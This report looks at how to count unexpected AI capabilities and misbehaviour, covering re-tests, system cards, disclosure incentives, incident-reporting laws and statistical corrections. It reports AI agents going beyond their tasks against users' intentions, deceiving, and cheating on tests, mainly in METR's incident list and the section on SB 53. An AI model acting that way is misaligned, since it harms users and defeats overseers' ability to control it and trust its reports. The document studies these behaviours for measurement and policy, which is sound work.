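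Newer models benefit more from larger token budgets. AISI estimates an 80% time horizon for hacking, meaning the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes 80% of the time. When the budget rose from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes to 4 hours for one recent model, and from about 2 hours to 14 hours at the frontier. If testers keep their budgets fixed, they will probably underestimate each new generation by more than the last, at least in hacking.

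But extra spending doesn't always help. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) compares budgets by calculating how each completed run would have scored with a lower spending limit, which keeps the model and the run the same. On Cybench, a hacking benchmark, success generally rose with spending. On BOTS v1, a benchmark for defensive security work, Claude Opus 4.8 got the highest score at a lower cost than some of its rivals. DeepSeek v4 Pro seemed to gain almost nothing from a larger budget on Cybench, but its original run had a low limit, so there was hardly any extra spending to examine, and it would be a mistake to record this as a failed re-test.

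### What "82%" means in *The Capability Frontier*

*The Capability Frontier* (Fowler, Smith and colleagues, 2026) gives a much larger number in its subtitle, "Benchmarks miss 82% of model performance". The 82% is a reduction in errors, and most of the set-up behind it involves combining many models. It does not mean that testers see only 18% of what a model can do.

Fowler and colleagues had 21 models answer every question in 16 benchmarks ten times. For each benchmark, they compared the best single model with an ideal selector:

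- If the selector knows in advance which model is most likely to get each question right, it makes 54% fewer errors than the best single model.
- If every model answers once and a perfect, free judge picks out any correct answer, there are 66% fewer errors.
- If every model answers ten times, there are 82% fewer. The judge then has 210 answers to choose from for each question.

On BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the best model scored 35.8% and the selector with 210 answers scored 77.5%, a 65% reduction in errors, from 64.2% to 22.5%. On one set of Python problems, the score rose only 2.6 points, from 97.4% to 100%, but errors fell by 100%. Across all the benchmarks, the average score rose about 13 points, from 82.4% to 95.2%, at roughly 55 times the cost.

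Combining models can reduce errors even if nobody has underestimated any of them. Suppose one model can do only algebra, another can do only geometry, and a test has equal amounts of both. Each model scores 50%, as its developer predicted, but a selector that sends each question to the right model scores 100%.

Assuming a perfect judge is also unrealistic for many tasks. GPQA Diamond consists of science questions with four answer options, so someone guessing at random ten times would pick the right answer at least once 94% of the time. The assumption is more reasonable for programming, because a user can often run the code to see whether it works.

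None of the three percentages isolates how much one model gains from repeated attempts, which is what matters for capability underestimates. The study is more useful here for its warning that researchers who choose the best of many noisy results partly select for luck. On BigCodeBench, the selector that picks one model per question seemed to score 53.6% before Fowler and colleagues corrected for this, and 49.1% afterwards. Anyone who re-tests a model with ten scaffolds and reports the best score has the same problem. One solution is to choose the scaffold using half of the tasks and report its score on the other half.

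### Published studies of old models

Thousands of papers report that AI performs poorly at some job, and many of these findings look like underestimates a year later. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models in medicine, law, programming, education or scientific reasoning, and used Epoch AI's capability index to compare the models tested with the best ones available at the time of testing.

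The median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best, and the gap was growing by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. But most papers did not give the date of testing, so the researchers had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points. The work in those papers may also have been more careful in other ways, so the typical gap remains uncertain.

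Many of the papers also omitted details of the model's setup. Only 21.2% of the full-text papers on reasoning models reported whether reasoning was switched on. Yet Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general.

This is a problem for readers, but it isn't evidence of thousands of missed abilities. If a paper reports that GPT-4o mini is bad at diagnosis and GPT-5.5 turns out to be good at it, the newer model is better. The paper missed an ability only if GPT-4o mini itself does well with a better set-up. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun the experiments, and they stress that they don't know whether any particular result would change. Also, a study of a released model usually comes too late to count as a pre-release expectation.

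### Re-tests of unchanged models

The clearest evidence of underestimates comes from retesting the same model. CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. In late November 2025, the team behind the Holistic Agent Leaderboard reported that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% with its standard scaffold. About a week later, the researcher Nicholas Carlini told the team that the model did far better with a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The team tested this and got 78%. After the team fixed grading errors that affected nine tasks, the score rose to 95%.

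The scaffold therefore accounted for 36 points of the underestimate and the grading for 17. The grading errors were hard to see when the team created the benchmark, because the best agent scored about 20% and few agents got far enough to have a correct answer rejected. But Opus 4.5 often solved tasks by valid methods that the team had not anticipated.

Claude Code also raised the scores of Claude Sonnet 4 and Sonnet 4.5 but lowered Opus 4.1's from 51% to 42%. With the team's own scaffold, Opus 4.5 had looked weaker than its predecessor. Using one scaffold for every model makes testing uniform, but it can still favor some models.

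METR has also revised its estimates for existing models. Its time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half of the time. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave new estimates for 14 models. The table includes four of its increases and the three from CORE-Bench, with delays worked out from each model's month of release:

| Model | Test | First estimate | Later estimate | Months from release to revision |
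|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | CORE-Bench | 42% | 78%, then 95% | about 1 at most |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | CORE-Bench | 44% | 62% | 2–3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | CORE-Bench | 33% | 47% | 6–7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | METR time horizon | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | 2–3 |
| GPT-5 | METR time horizon | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | 5–6 |
| Claude Opus 4 | METR time horizon | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | 8–9 |
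| o3 | METR time horizon | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | 9–10 |

The METR revisions are poor evidence of missed abilities. METR had expanded its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and attributed most of the changes to the new tasks and to chance. The new figure for GPT-5 is well inside the old margin of error of 68 to 281 minutes. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. Someone compiling a count from only the increases would end up with a list of underestimates, even though the revisions went in both directions.

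Corrections can also lower recent models' scores. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a statistical mistake that METR fixed in March. The fix reduced recent models' time horizons by up to 20%, according to 4o4 AI's summary of the note.

The CORE-Bench cases are stronger because the tasks stayed the same and only the scaffold changed. Opus 4.5 is the clearest case, since Claude Code was already available when the model was released. For Sonnet 4, part of the gain may come from improvements to Claude Code in the following months, so this case could reflect an ability added later. None of the three is strictly a capability surprise, because the leaderboard tests models that are already public, so its low scores were not pre-release expectations. Google DeepMind's recalculated score on AI research tasks comes closer to being one, because DeepMind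 had published the low figure itself.

The delays in the table reflect when people looked. All three CORE-Bench revisions came from one person's interest in Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4's higher score took over six months to appear mainly because nobody had run that comparison, which may have been no harder in June than in December. The table also can't include underestimates that nobody has found yet (the section on correcting the counts covers the arithmetic).

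### Are capability surprises really quieter?

It is tempting to assume that misbehavior makes headlines while abilities stay hidden. There are clear exceptions on both sides:

| | Came to light quickly | Took months |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | o3 works out where a photo was taken | GPT-3 does better when it reasons step by step |
| Behavior | GPT-4o flatters its users | GPT-5.1 and its successors keep mentioning goblins |

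OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and users soon found that it could often work out where a photo had been taken. Willison (2025) described a contest on April 28 in which o3 narrowly beat a highly ranked player of GeoGuessr, a location-guessing game. The model also noticed when the player had planted false coordinates in the image files. Anyone with an account could try this on a holiday photo and post the result, so the news spread fast.

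But an older model could do much the same. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT is now a potent tool for finding the locations of photos* cites TechCrunch's finding that GPT-4o usually gave the same correct answer as o3 and sometimes did better. The skill attracted wide attention only when people had a new model to experiment with, so although the famous discovery came quickly for o3, it came 11 months after GPT-4o became available. Anyone compiling a count would still have to check what OpenAI had written about the skill before counting either model as a surprise.

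ChatGPT's habit of mentioning goblins was slow to attract serious attention, even though it appeared in ordinary conversations. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the company first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, when users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% after the model's launch, but OpenAI did not find this alarming. The habit became much more obvious after GPT-5.4, and the company traced it to training for a "Nerdy" personality, which had rewarded metaphors about creatures. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of "goblin".

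OpenAI published the explanation on April 29, 2026, about five months after it noticed the pattern. Meanwhile, it had begun training GPT-5.5, which also showed the pattern. People had noticed it, including a safety researcher who saw a few goblins and gremlins in answers and asked that the November check include them. But one goblin in an answer can seem harmless or even charming, so it did not show that anything was wrong. Similarly, Anthropic did not find the earliest of its four hacking-test incidents, from January 2026, until August.

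How fast a surprise surfaces seems to depend largely on whether an ordinary user can recognize it from one easily produced example. Users can recognize flattery this way, or the ability to tell where a photo was taken. They can't recognize a slightly raised rate of some odd phrase this way, or the ability to reproduce scientific papers, which takes a good scaffold and careful grading to demonstrate. The most dangerous abilities are probably also hard to recognize, since few users have the expertise to test for them and safeguards block many attempts. This is a decent reason to think that capability surprises attract less notice on average than behavioral ones, but these few cases can't establish it. A compiler should therefore estimate reporting probabilities separately for surprises that are easy and hard to demonstrate, rather than use one figure for all capability surprises and another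 for all behavioral ones.

Attention also depends on what else is in the news. One reader wrote in *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1* that Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that was getting a lot of attention that week, seemed to have overshadowed METR's revision. This is only one person's impression, but it fits the idea that strange behavior is easier to talk about than a revised estimate.

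### Where to look

Evaluators' own revisions are the best place to start, because they often give the old and new scores for the same model. Some are easy to miss, such as the short update about the new scaffold below the benchmark description on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard page. Useful search terms include "solved", "new scaffold", "updated results" and "outperforms", combined with the name of an older model.

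METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that METR may measure a model some time after its release or not at all. Its January revision covered only 14 of the 33 models METR had measured before, partly because some were no longer available. Once a developer withdraws a model without publishing its weights, outsiders can no longer test it for capabilities that earlier testing missed.

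Corrected system cards are rarer but more valuable, since they show what the developer expected. The compiler should save a dated copy of each card at release and compare it with later versions. User discoveries are good leads for everyday skills if the user names the exact model and shows the prompt. A demonstration with an unnamed model in a commercial product could reflect an unannounced upgrade.

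The most useful research papers test one model with several set-ups, or train a model with public weights and compare it with the original. Gringras and Salahshoor offer an online tool that shows how far a given paper's model was from the frontier, which can help exclude cases where only the model has changed.

For every case, the compiler should record the model version, both set-ups, the release date of any new tool, and the dates of the old and new estimates. The compiler should also record re-tests that found no additional capability. For example, Opus 4.1 did worse with Claude Code, and the models in McFadyen and colleagues' study gained almost nothing from extra tokens on HealthBench. If a compiler includes 12 re-tests that raised the estimate and leaves out 48 that didn't, the file will make it look as if testers nearly always underestimate their models, when only a fifth of the re-tests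 raised the estimate.

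## Reading system cards and other developer disclosures

A re-test can show that a model can do more than its first score suggested. To learn whether that contradicts anything the developer expected, someone counting surprises needs the developer's statements from before release, which are usually in the system card.

### What a card provides

A system card is dated and covers a particular model, which makes it the best widely available source of pre-release expectations. It also helps people who count surprises distinguish wrong predictions from outcomes that nobody tried to predict.

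SB 53, California's law on frontier AI (the most powerful general-purpose models), now requires developers to publish some of this information in a transparency report for each new model. According to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), they can include the required information in a system card.

Outsiders can also compare a card with the developer's published policies. In May 2026 OpenAI published a policy under which it would rate each new model from one to three on four kinds of risk, including loss of control. Nolan and Forlini (2026) report in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, found no such ratings in the cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The group alleges that OpenAI broke California's SB 53, which requires large developers to follow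 their own published policies. OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complied. It assessed the models under another of its policies, but the Midas Project points out that that policy doesn't cover loss of control.

Whoever is right about the law, OpenAI published no rating that a later event could contradict. Unless the card contains some other claim about loss of control, the compiler should record the subject as "unaddressed" and not assume that OpenAI considered the risk low.

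Even a published rating may be hard to check. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria, and the highest score was 34%. Many of the policies' thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions, which makes a system card's statement that a model falls below such a threshold vague too.

### A longer search finds more

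Suppose two developers have equally well-behaved models. Each model shows ten kinds of misconduct, and each kind occurs in 1 of every 10,000 test runs. One developer reads the transcripts of 50,000 runs and the other reads 1,000. The chance of seeing a given kind of misconduct at least once in n runs is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

The first developer has a 99% chance of finding each kind of misconduct, and the second has about a 10% chance. The first developer's system card will probably list all ten kinds and the second's about one, which makes the more careful developer's model look worse.

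If the second developer reports how many runs it searched, readers can calculate how high the true rate could still be. When a search of n independent runs finds no cases, the 95% upper confidence bound on the rate is about 3/n. For 1,000 runs that is 3 in 1,000, or 30 times the true rate in this example. Readers can't calculate this bound if a card reports "no cases" without the number of runs. The calculation also assumes that the searcher recognizes every case, and Anthropic's audit of its hacking tests shows that even a deliberate search can miss one.

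The tests in a system card do not show how often a behavior occurs in ordinary use, because the developer chose the situations and the model may have recognized some of them as tests. A card is good evidence that the behavior it describes can happen. It can also support a comparison between two models from the same developer, if the developer ran the same tests on both and searched the results equally hard.

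### METR's list of 44 incidents

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* combines disclosures from several developers and lists 44 cases in which an AI agent took steps clearly against its user's intention.

| Source | Incidents | Selection |
|---|---|---|
| METR's tests of models that companies shared with it | 18 | METR picked the ones it found most interesting |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 | An AI agent searched public documents, and METR kept every incident with enough detail |
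| An OpenAI blog post | 3 | As above |
| Companies that shared incidents anonymously | 2 | The companies chose what to share |

Of the 24 incidents from public sources, 21 involve Anthropic, 3 involve OpenAI, and none involve Google or Meta. Ranking developers by these counts would put Anthropic last because it disclosed the incidents in its system cards. If it had left them out, its public total would have been zero and the whole list would have shrunk to 23, even though its models would have behaved the same.

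Such a ranking would also favor companies that disclose vaguely, because METR included only incidents that developers had described in enough detail. A company could improve its position by replacing a page about each incident with one sentence about "occasional overreach". Google's count of zero is not evidence of good conduct. On Gray Swan's later tests, which put every model through the same scenarios, one of Google's models cheated more often than any other.

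The list is no better for comparing Anthropic's own models. It has 13 incidents from the card for Claude Mythos Preview, 7 from the card for Opus 4.7 and 1 from the card for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview may have behaved worse, or people may have given it more work, or Anthropic may have searched harder and written more. The counts don't help distinguish these explanations.

Percentages calculated from the list have the same weakness. METR found that 25 of the 44 incidents (57%) involved both overreach (the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception. The share among all such misconduct may differ, because METR had found more than 100 cases of cheating in its own tests and chose 18 after a quick review, and a case with some deception is probably more interesting than one without.

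Most of the 21 incidents from system cards are also unsuitable for a count of behavioral surprises, because Anthropic had described the conduct in the cards.

Like the cases from X, the list shows that such conduct happens outside contrived experiments. METR left out tests designed to provoke misconduct, and it believes most of the incidents from public sources occurred during real use. But there may have been much more severe incidents that companies did not catch or did not report.

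### What the companies could withhold

METR collected the incidents for an assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, which gave it access to internal models and private information. METR is unusually open about the terms of this access in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

Any company could leave METR's project without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its private information. A company could also redact or anonymize that information, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the redaction highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR held back some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main assessment. It also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so using its list to rank them would go against the project's design.

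Readers therefore can't tell from the published evidence whether a fifth company took part and left after seeing the results.

The terms were still better than METR's earlier arrangements, under which companies had to approve certain reports. This time the companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it. METR also stated that, except where noted, the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions. This is less reassuring for someone counting incidents, because a third anonymous incident much like the other two might not affect METR's conclusions but would still belong in the count.

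### Reasons to publish and reasons to keep quiet

A developer that unexpectedly finds its model is better at mathematics or programming will want to announce it, because better scores attract customers. But the developer will probably present the result as progress and not as a correction of the system card, so anyone counting surprises has to read product announcements too.

Dangerous abilities are different, because disclosing them can be expensive. In August 2026 OpenAI said that its upcoming model Astra had reached the company's "critical" threshold for hacking skill. It paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes the company as saying that its new security measures had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company that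 wanted to avoid such costs and delays could test less thoroughly. If it discovers the ability only after release, it has a further reason not to disclose it, because the discovery shows that its tests were too weak and that it may have chosen its safeguards for a less capable model.

Bad behavior can damage a company's reputation and lead to lawsuits. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that this discourages companies from even writing down incidents, since opposing lawyers may obtain the records. McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, cites a March 2026 trial in which a jury found Meta and Google liable for social media addiction while about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending. Many companies instead collect complaints, bug reports and reports of model flaws, without calling them harms or incidents. An auditor who searched a company's files only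 for "incident" would miss these.

On the other hand, a frank account can build trust, and it lets the company explain the event before somebody else does. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, says that no disclosure rule in California covered the Hugging Face event and that OpenAI revealed it voluntarily. But Hugging Face was the victim and could have gone public itself, so OpenAI could hardly rely on secrecy.

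OpenAI then asked California to extend SB 53, a law it had once opposed, to models still in training or testing. One expert told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI might partly want to prevent a catastrophe, but stricter rules could also hold back its competitors. The request might also help reassure regulators and investors. Outsiders can't measure how much each motive contributed.

These examples suggest that the chance of disclosure depends more on who benefits and who else knows than on whether a surprise concerns capability or behavior. Developers have good reason to disclose abilities that attract customers and misconduct that a victim could expose, but much less reason to disclose dangerous abilities they discovered late or misconduct that appears only in their own logs. Anyone compiling counts should therefore record who besides the developer could have revealed each case.

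### When silence is bad news

A famous argument in economics implies that readers should treat a company's silence as bad news. Sanford Grossman made this argument in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981), and Paul Milgrom made it in *Good News and Bad News* (1981).

Suppose five developers test their models for honesty, and the scores are 90, 70, 50, 30 and 10 out of 100. Each developer can publish its score or say nothing, but cannot lie. If all five stay silent, customers assume that each model scored the average, 50, so the developers with 90 and 70 gain by publishing. The other three average 30, so the developer with 50 publishes as well. The remaining two average 20, so the developer with 30 also publishes. Only the developer with 10 stays silent, and everybody can work out that it has the worst model.

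Ronald Dye showed in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) that the argument fails if outsiders don't know whether the developer has run the test. A developer with a terrible score can then withhold it and look the same as one that has no score to publish.

To see how much this matters, suppose that scores are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, and that a share p of developers have not run the test and cannot prove it. Customers judge a silent developer by the average of all silent ones. A developer that knows its score publishes only if the score is above that average, which gives the cutoff

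100 × √p ÷ (1 + √p)

If 25% of developers have not run the test, the cutoff is about 33. A third of the other 75% have scores below this and stay silent. They make up another 25% of all developers, so half of the silent developers are hiding a bad score. If only 4% have not run the test, the cutoff falls to about 17, and four out of five silent developers are hiding a bad score.

An omission is more informative when outsiders know that nearly every developer runs the test. Readers can reasonably suspect a poor result if a system card omits a standard programming benchmark, but if the card doesn't mention agents that deceive their users, the developer may never have searched its logs for them. OpenAI's missing risk ratings fall in between. The company had promised to produce them, which makes their absence more suspicious, but it may have considered its other assessment sufficient.

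The 1981 argument also assumes that everyone agrees on which results are good news. People mostly agree about honesty, but not about hacking skill, because a high score might attract security firms and alarm regulators. A developer could hide a low score from security firms or a high score from regulators, so readers can't tell from a missing score whether to raise or lower their estimate.

Dye's result suggests that silence is fairly safe as long as nobody knows whether a company has searched. If a written record can also help plaintiffs, the company may prefer not to search at all. Silence about a test's result would be much more informative if every developer had to run the test and confirm that it had done so.

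### What company filings disclose

Companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, must describe in their filings any risk that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. They can face legal liability for misleading statements. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) tested whether these filings cover the harm that AI actually does.

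They merged the AI Incident Database, the AIAAIC database and the OECD monitor into 9,001 incidents. Claude Opus 5.5 sorted the incidents and the warnings in 18,229 filings into the same 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had made filings both before and after the event, so the researchers could check whether it had disclosed that type of risk:

| When the company disclosed the type of risk | Incidents | Share |
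|---|---|---|
| Before the incident and in the next filing | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after the incident | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before the incident | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had disclosed that type of risk. Its filings did not cover the type of risk in another incident that month, when changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%.

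The 845 incidents in the first row provide fewer than 845 useful predictions, because almost half of the valid matches rest on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. A warning that AI might cause some type of harm can't turn out wrong, and neither can a developer's statement that it "cannot rule out" an ability. Such warnings include no rate and often no product name.

Common types of harm also match such warnings easily. Companies had warned in advance of the right type of risk for 62% of system failures, such as false answers, security weaknesses and unreliable systems. When the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year, the figure was still 54%. Most of the apparent foresight may therefore come from companies listing common risks. Chance matches can't explain the low figure for harm to society at large, such as disinformation.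 Companies had warned in advance of only 1% of those incidents, compared with 29% after shuffling.

The share of incidents without a matching disclosure fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies may have become more careful, or they may just be listing more warnings. Allmendinger and colleagues mention a precedent from cybersecurity, where the SEC's 2011 guidance led companies to disclose the risk whether or not they were particularly exposed, which made the warnings a weaker guide to later breaches.

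Filings are a poor place to find new cases. Companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%), and another 23 led them to revise a warning to mention the specific technology, product or harm. All 1,901 were already in public databases, so companies had little left to hide. They probably report an even smaller share of the incidents that nobody else has noticed.

The study can't settle how capability surprises compare with behavioral surprises. Its "system failures" include both kinds, along with many cases that were neither, and its databases exclude harmless abilities. It also leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were not registered with the SEC. OpenAI had more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

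### What the law makes developers report

Laws written specifically for AI could fill some of these gaps, but their definitions are narrow. California State Assembly documents give four kinds of "critical safety incident" under SB 53:

- Somebody steals, changes or gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
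- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this.

The last kind is the only one that doesn't require actual harm, but Goodwin explains that the deception must still show a materially increased catastrophic risk. The law therefore covers a few behavioral surprises, but it covers a capability surprise only if the ability contributes to one of the four events.

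The reporting threshold is high. According to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026), California said that even the Hugging Face event did not have to be reported.

Here is how the three main laws stood in December 2026:

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In effect since January 2026 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | In force since August 2024, with duties phased in |
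| Who receives reports | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | The state | National authorities or the EU AI Office |
| What the public sees | An anonymized annual summary | Reports are exempt from public records law | No duty to publish reports |
| Harmless capability surprises | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Behavioral surprises | Only severe cases | Only severe cases | Only "serious incidents" |

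Under SB 53, a developer has 15 days after discovering an incident to report it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The law, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, also lets members of the public submit reports, but it exempts all of these reports from California's public records law. Large developers also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. These summaries could be an excellent source of dated expectations, but they are also confidential.

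The public will get an annual report, with the first due January 1, 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*). The state has to anonymize the report (CalMatters, 2025), so readers won't learn which models were involved. A compiler could use it as a minimum count of severe incidents, but couldn't compare those incidents with system cards to see which were surprises.

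New York's governor signed amendments in March 2026 that brought the RAISE Act closer to California's law, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The laws still differ on the deadline for reporting incidents, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* gives as 72 hours. The state opened its registration portal for large developers on November 10, and the public won't be able to request the incident reports, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). A week later, the attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law with incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

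The EU AI Act applies to a wider range of companies. According to Mengesha and colleagues, who describe the rules as of May 2026, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" report serious incidents to the EU AI Office, while providers and deployers of high-risk systems report to national authorities. Nobody has to combine the two sets of reports or publish them. The Act and its code of practice also require providers to monitor their systems after release. This monitoring could produce the rates in real use that system cards lack, but neither document specifies how to analyze the data. The Act's duties start on different dates, so a compiler also has to check which applied when an incident occurred.

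Compulsory reporting has advantages for counting. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, found that voluntary reporting in US healthcare left out incidents and produced data that researchers couldn't compare. They recommend compulsory reports on a standard form, alongside voluntary reports and reports from the public. Compulsory reporting also has to be enforced. ARI, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and has to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

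California may soon ask developers for more, though these are still proposals. In November 2026 the state published recommendations to expand incident reporting and require independent testing (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January (Newsroom America, *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action*, 2026).

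Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify* that SB 53 is meant to produce more evidence about AI risks for future policy. More reports of severe incidents would add to that evidence, but they would further skew the comparison between capability and behavioral surprises, because nearly all the additional cases would concern conduct or harm. A law that covered both kinds of surprise would have to require developers to report any later finding that materially contradicts a claim in a model's transparency report, even if nobody was harmed.

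## Correcting the counts for missing and late reports

No law makes developers report every surprise, so anyone comparing counts of capability and behavioral surprises has to estimate how many cases are missing. They can borrow methods from epidemiologists, ecologists and drug regulators, who have long had the same problem.

### Surprises that have not surfaced yet

Let F(t) be the share of surprises that surface within time t of a model's release, out of all those that will ever surface. Then

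estimated total = surprises recorded so far ÷ F(t)

Suppose that six months after a group of models comes out, a compiler has found 9 behavioral surprises and 3 capability surprises. If 90% of behavioral surprises and 30% of capability surprises surface within six months, the estimated totals are 9 ÷ 0.9 = 10 behavioral surprises and 3 ÷ 0.3 = 10 capability surprises. Epidemiologists call this kind of correction nowcasting, which *Generative Bayesian modeling to nowcast the effective reproduction number* (2023) describes as estimating the events that have happened but nobody has reported yet.

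The capability estimate of 10 is less reliable than the behavioral estimate of 10. One more case would raise the capability estimate by more than 3, but the behavioral estimate by only about 1. The capability estimate would also change to 15 if the true share were 20%, or to 7.5 if it were 40%. If a compiler has found no cases, the estimate is zero whatever the share is. The formula also leaves out surprises that will never surface, such as an ability that nobody ever tests for.

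### Why the delay curve comes out too short

The shares have to be estimated from past cases, but a compiler knows the delay only for surprises that have already surfaced. Charniga, Park and colleagues call this problem right truncation in *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* (2024). Recent data contain the short delays but not yet the long ones, so the average delay looks shorter than it is.

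Suppose that 40% of capability surprises surface in the first year after release, 30% in the second and 30% in the third. Developers released models three years, two years and one year ago, and each group has 100 surprises:

| Models released | Surfaced in first year | In second year | In third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three years ago | 40 | 30 | 30 |
| Two years ago | 40 | 30 | Not yet |
| One year ago | 40 | Not yet | Not yet |
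| Total | 120 | 60 | 30 |

Of the 210 known surprises, 120 (57%) surfaced within a year. A compiler who used 57% instead of the true 40% would estimate 70 surprises for the newest models instead of 100. The underestimate is larger if newer groups have more surprises. If the three groups had 100, 200 and 400 surprises, 70% of the known ones would have surfaced within a year, and the estimate for the newest models would be 229 instead of 400.

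This error affects the comparison because it is larger for whichever kind of surprise surfaces more slowly. If all behavioral surprises surfaced within a year, their curve would be correct, and only the capability total would be too low.

The solution is to estimate each step of the curve using only models old enough to have data for it, as *Real-Time Estimation of COVID-19 Infections* (2021) does with delays in reporting infections. In the example, only the oldest models have three years of data, and 70% of their surprises surfaced within two years. The two older groups together had 140 surprises within two years, of which 80 (57%) surfaced in the first. Multiplying 0.70 by 0.57 gives 0.40, the correct share for the first year. The answer is the same if the number of surprises doubles every year.

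A compiler cannot use the data to estimate delays longer than the oldest models have been available, whatever the method. If each group had another 50 surprises that took more than three years to surface, the true first-year share would be 40 out of 150, or 27%. A compiler can fit a smooth curve and extend it to longer delays, but the extension is a guess.

Charniga and colleagues recommend following cases forward in this way from the first event (here, the release), instead of looking back from recent reports. They warn that even their preferred method did poorly in simulations with very rapid growth and long delays, conditions that may well apply to capability surprises. Their approach also assumes that delays stay the same over time, but a prompted search can turn up old cases all at once.

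### Surprises on neither list

Some surprises, even old ones, are missing because no compiler picked them up. The overlap between two lists gives some idea of how many surprises are on neither. Ecologists estimate the size of animal populations this way. They catch, mark and release some animals, and later check how many in a second catch have marks.

The usual formula is Chapman's, which *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives as

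estimated total = (n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of cases on the two lists and m is the number on both. Take two invented lists of 40 and 30 surprises that share 12. The estimate is 41 × 31 ÷ 13 − 1, or about 97. The lists contain 58 different surprises between them, so about 39 are on neither.

Of the 30 surprises on the second list, 12, or 40%, are also on the first. If the second list is a fair sample of all surprises, the first list contains 40% of them. Since the first list has 40 surprises, the estimated total is 40 ÷ 0.4 = 100. Chapman's formula adds 1 to each count to correct for a bias in small samples.

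*What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026) also gives the variance of the estimate:

(n₁ + 1)(n₂ + 1)(n₁ − m)(n₂ − m) ÷ [(m + 1)²(m + 2)]

In the example, the variance is about 271. The standard error is its square root, 16.5, so the 95% interval runs from about 65 to 129.

Shorter lists give far less stable results. Lists of 8 and 6 capability surprises imply a total of 20 if they share two cases, about 31 if they share one, and 62 if they share none. A compiler who twice fails to notice that two entries describe the same surprise could therefore triple the estimate. False entries also inflate the estimate. If the first list were complete and correct, but only 20 of the 30 entries on the second were genuine, the simple version of the calculation would give a total 1.5 times the true number. Lists drawn from social media are at risk of this because some of the reported misconduct may be ordinary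 error.

### Lists that are not independent

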